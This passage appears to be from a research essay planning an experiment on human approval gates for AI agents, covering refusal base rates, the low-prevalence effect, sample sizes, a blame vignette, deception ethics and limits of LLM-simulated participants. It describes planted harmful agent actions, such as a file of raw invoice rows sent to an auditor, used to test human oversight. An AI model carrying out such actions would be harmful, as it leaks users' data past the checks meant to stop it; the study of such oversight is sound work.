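| Unsafe requests refused | 3,790 of 5,000 | 76 of 100 |
| Safe requests refused | 710 of 5,000 | 1,406 of 9,900 |
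| Share of refusals that are right | 84% | 5% |

The reviewer tells safe requests from unsafe ones equally well in both columns. But when only 1% of requests are unsafe, 19 of every 20 refusals block legitimate work.

The ledger's extra refusals are also harder to justify when unsafe requests are rare. *Beyond Accuracy* compares overseers by a weighted sum of their missed errors and false alarms. By that method, replacing the short description with the ledger is worthwhile in a test where half the requests are unsafe, even if a missed harm counts only a fifth as much as a wrongly refused request. If only 1% are unsafe, a missed harm has to count about 19 times as much as a wrongly refused request.

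These calculations assume that people behave the same way when unsafe requests are rare, but people probably don't. Psychologists have studied this in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in images of baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

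Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion shifted by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity did not change detectably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can indicate publication bias.

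If approvals work the same way, people should be more willing to approve requests when unsafe ones are rare. Suppose the ledger's users kept their $d'$ of 1.77, but their criterion rose from 0.19 to 1.0. They would then refuse only 3% of safe requests, but they would approve 55% of unsafe ones. If 1% of requests were unsafe, about 13% of their refusals would be correct, up from 5%.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. Inattention at a gate would affect refusal rates differently from a change of criterion. A ledger user who approved half of all requests without reading them would refuse about 38% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones, which lowers $d'$ to about 1.16. Researchers running this test should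 therefore report refusal rates for both safe and unsafe requests at early and late positions.

Searching an image differs from judging a request, and the results depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they were right. In some related classification tasks without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to count more borderline cases as targets. Users of agents seldom learn straight away whether an approval was a mistake, so the planned experiment gives participants no immediate feedback.

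The plan includes only one planted unsafe action per person because planting more, though it would give the researchers more data, would also change how people behave. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students did 250 searches, 10% of which contained a target. Adding 50 searches that contained known targets, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the original targets. Further experiments suggested that the added targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets that resembled them. A participant who has already caught three planted emails may therefore read the fourth more carefully than an ordinary user would.

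A company might want this effect and plant harmless test requests to keep its reviewers alert. Airports do something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. But the evidence from other fields is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

### How many people the experiment needs

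Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

In the ledger study, participants approved 32.5% of unsafe requests with the full log and 24.2% with the ledger. A study would need about 459 decisions per group to detect a difference of that size.

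Decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another, so six decisions from one person provide less information than six from different people. If each person makes $m$ decisions with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the researchers must multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With six unsafe requests per person and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.5, so the study would need $459 \times 1.5 / 6$, or about 115 people per group, compared with 20 in the ledger study.

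A design with one planted action per person needs no such correction, but it yields only one decision from each person. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Detecting a doubling from that rate to 27.2% would take about 134 people per group, and detecting a rise to 20% would take about 532.

The plan has 12 combinations of gate and display. The number of people it needs depends on the question:

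| Question | People per combination | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Does one gate double the harm stopped, averaged over displays? | 45 | 540 |
| Does a display double it at one particular gate? | 134 | 1,608 |
| Does a display double it at one gate but do nothing at another? | 234 | 2,808 |

All three rows start from 13.6%. The last question is the main reason for testing gates and displays together, but it needs the most participants. A team that can recruit only 1,000 people might do better to drop two of the gates than to split participants across all 12 combinations.

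### A linked vignette

A separate group of people judges who is responsible when the agent does harm. Each person reads one version of the invoice case, in which report.csv reaches the auditor and a vendor complains. The versions differ in three ways:

- **Approval:** the agent shows a message and the user approves, or the agent shows the same message as a notice and goes ahead without asking.
- **Information:** the message gives only the file name and recipient, or it also states that the file contains raw invoice rows.
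- **Earlier messages:** the user has already seen two harmless messages that day, or 60.

In the versions without approval, the user receives the same information through a notice, so the researchers can combine all three details into eight versions. Readers rate the user, the agent, its developer and the attacker on separate scales from 0 to 100.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 200 readers are enough to detect a 10-point effect of approval. Testing whether that effect is 10 points larger when the message revealed the harm would take about 785 readers.

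If readers blame a person more for approving an action even when the message hid the harm, that would support the worry about moral crumple zones. If they blame the approver less after 60 messages than after two, they probably accept fatigue as an excuse. The researchers can also tell participants in the main experiment what their agent did and ask them to rate their own responsibility on the same scale. They could then compare the ratings of people who approved the harm with those of readers who judged an approver.

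### Results for and against each gate

| Gate | Would count in its favour | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Less harm than with the risky-only gate, even at the 55th action | Many people switch it off, or it stops little harm late in the session |
| Risky actions only | At least as little harm as asking every time, with less work blocked | The rule misses much of the harm, or people approve most of what it flags |
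| Plan only | People reject plans with planted errors and accept sound ones | Errors that enter later do as much harm as with no gate |
| None | People who watch and interrupt stop about as much harm as those with a gate | Another gate prevents clearly more harm without blocking much work |

A display should count as useful only if the informative version prevents more harm than the uninformative one. If both prevent the same amount, a reminder to be careful might work just as well. A gate that leads people to delegate more is an improvement only if the total harm, including harm from the extra tasks, stays acceptable.

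Some of these outcomes involve two gates doing about equally well, which a non-significant difference is not enough to show. If both gates stop about 13.6% of planted actions, showing that they differ by less than five percentage points would take about 800 people per gate. Hossain and colleagues had this problem when they compared legitimate approvals between the ledger and the log.

### Deception, debriefing and preregistration

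The experiment works only if participants don't know about the planted action. In the consent form, the researchers can truthfully say that they are studying how people work with an agent and will explain some details only at the end. An ethics board should review the plan, since participants may be embarrassed to learn that they approved something harmful.

Before revealing anything, the researchers ask what participants thought the study was about. They then explain the planted action, say that most people in a similar study missed the one planted there, and tell anyone who saw the uninformative display that its marks were random. Everyone receives the full bonus, because it would be unfair to cut someone's bonus for failing a hidden test. Participants can also withdraw their data.

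Before collecting data, the researchers publicly commit to the main outcome, the comparisons they will treat as decisive, the number of participants and how they will handle people who leave early. They also set the largest amount of blocked work they would accept for each harm prevented. Without these commitments, they could search across 12 groups and six outcomes and find a favourable comparison for almost any gate. They keep people who guessed the study's purpose in the main analysis and run a second analysis without them.

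### Why language models can't replace the participants

The evidence so far suggests that simulating 1,608 people with a language model could give badly wrong results, though it would be much cheaper than recruiting them.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave language models the questions from *Rel-A.I.*, in which people decided whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. The best model's reliance rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with people would be off by about 3.5 points, and that assuming no difference between subjects would be off by 4.6.

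They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines. GPT-5.2's response to an AI's credibility labels was close in size to the human response, while a small Llama model's was much larger. But researchers could tell which model was right only because they already had the human data.

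Simulated participants may also produce effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison across 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. This would be a serious problem when testing the uninformative display, which may well have no effect.

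The behaviour under test is especially hard to simulate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users work with the same customer service agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting. Models also don't get tired over a long questionnaire. Some researchers count this as an advantage, but it would remove much of what a test of approval fatigue is supposed to measure.

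Models can still help with preparation. Hullman and colleagues consider simulations useful for finding flaws in a design and choosing what to test on people. They also describe statistical methods that can make estimates more precise by combining model predictions with human data, if certain assumptions hold. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to check whether different groups would interpret a question as the researchers intended. The choice of model matters even for a pilot. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. A team could therefore ask several models what "low confidence" means on an approval prompt, fix any wording they interpret differently, and then try the new version on a few dozen people.
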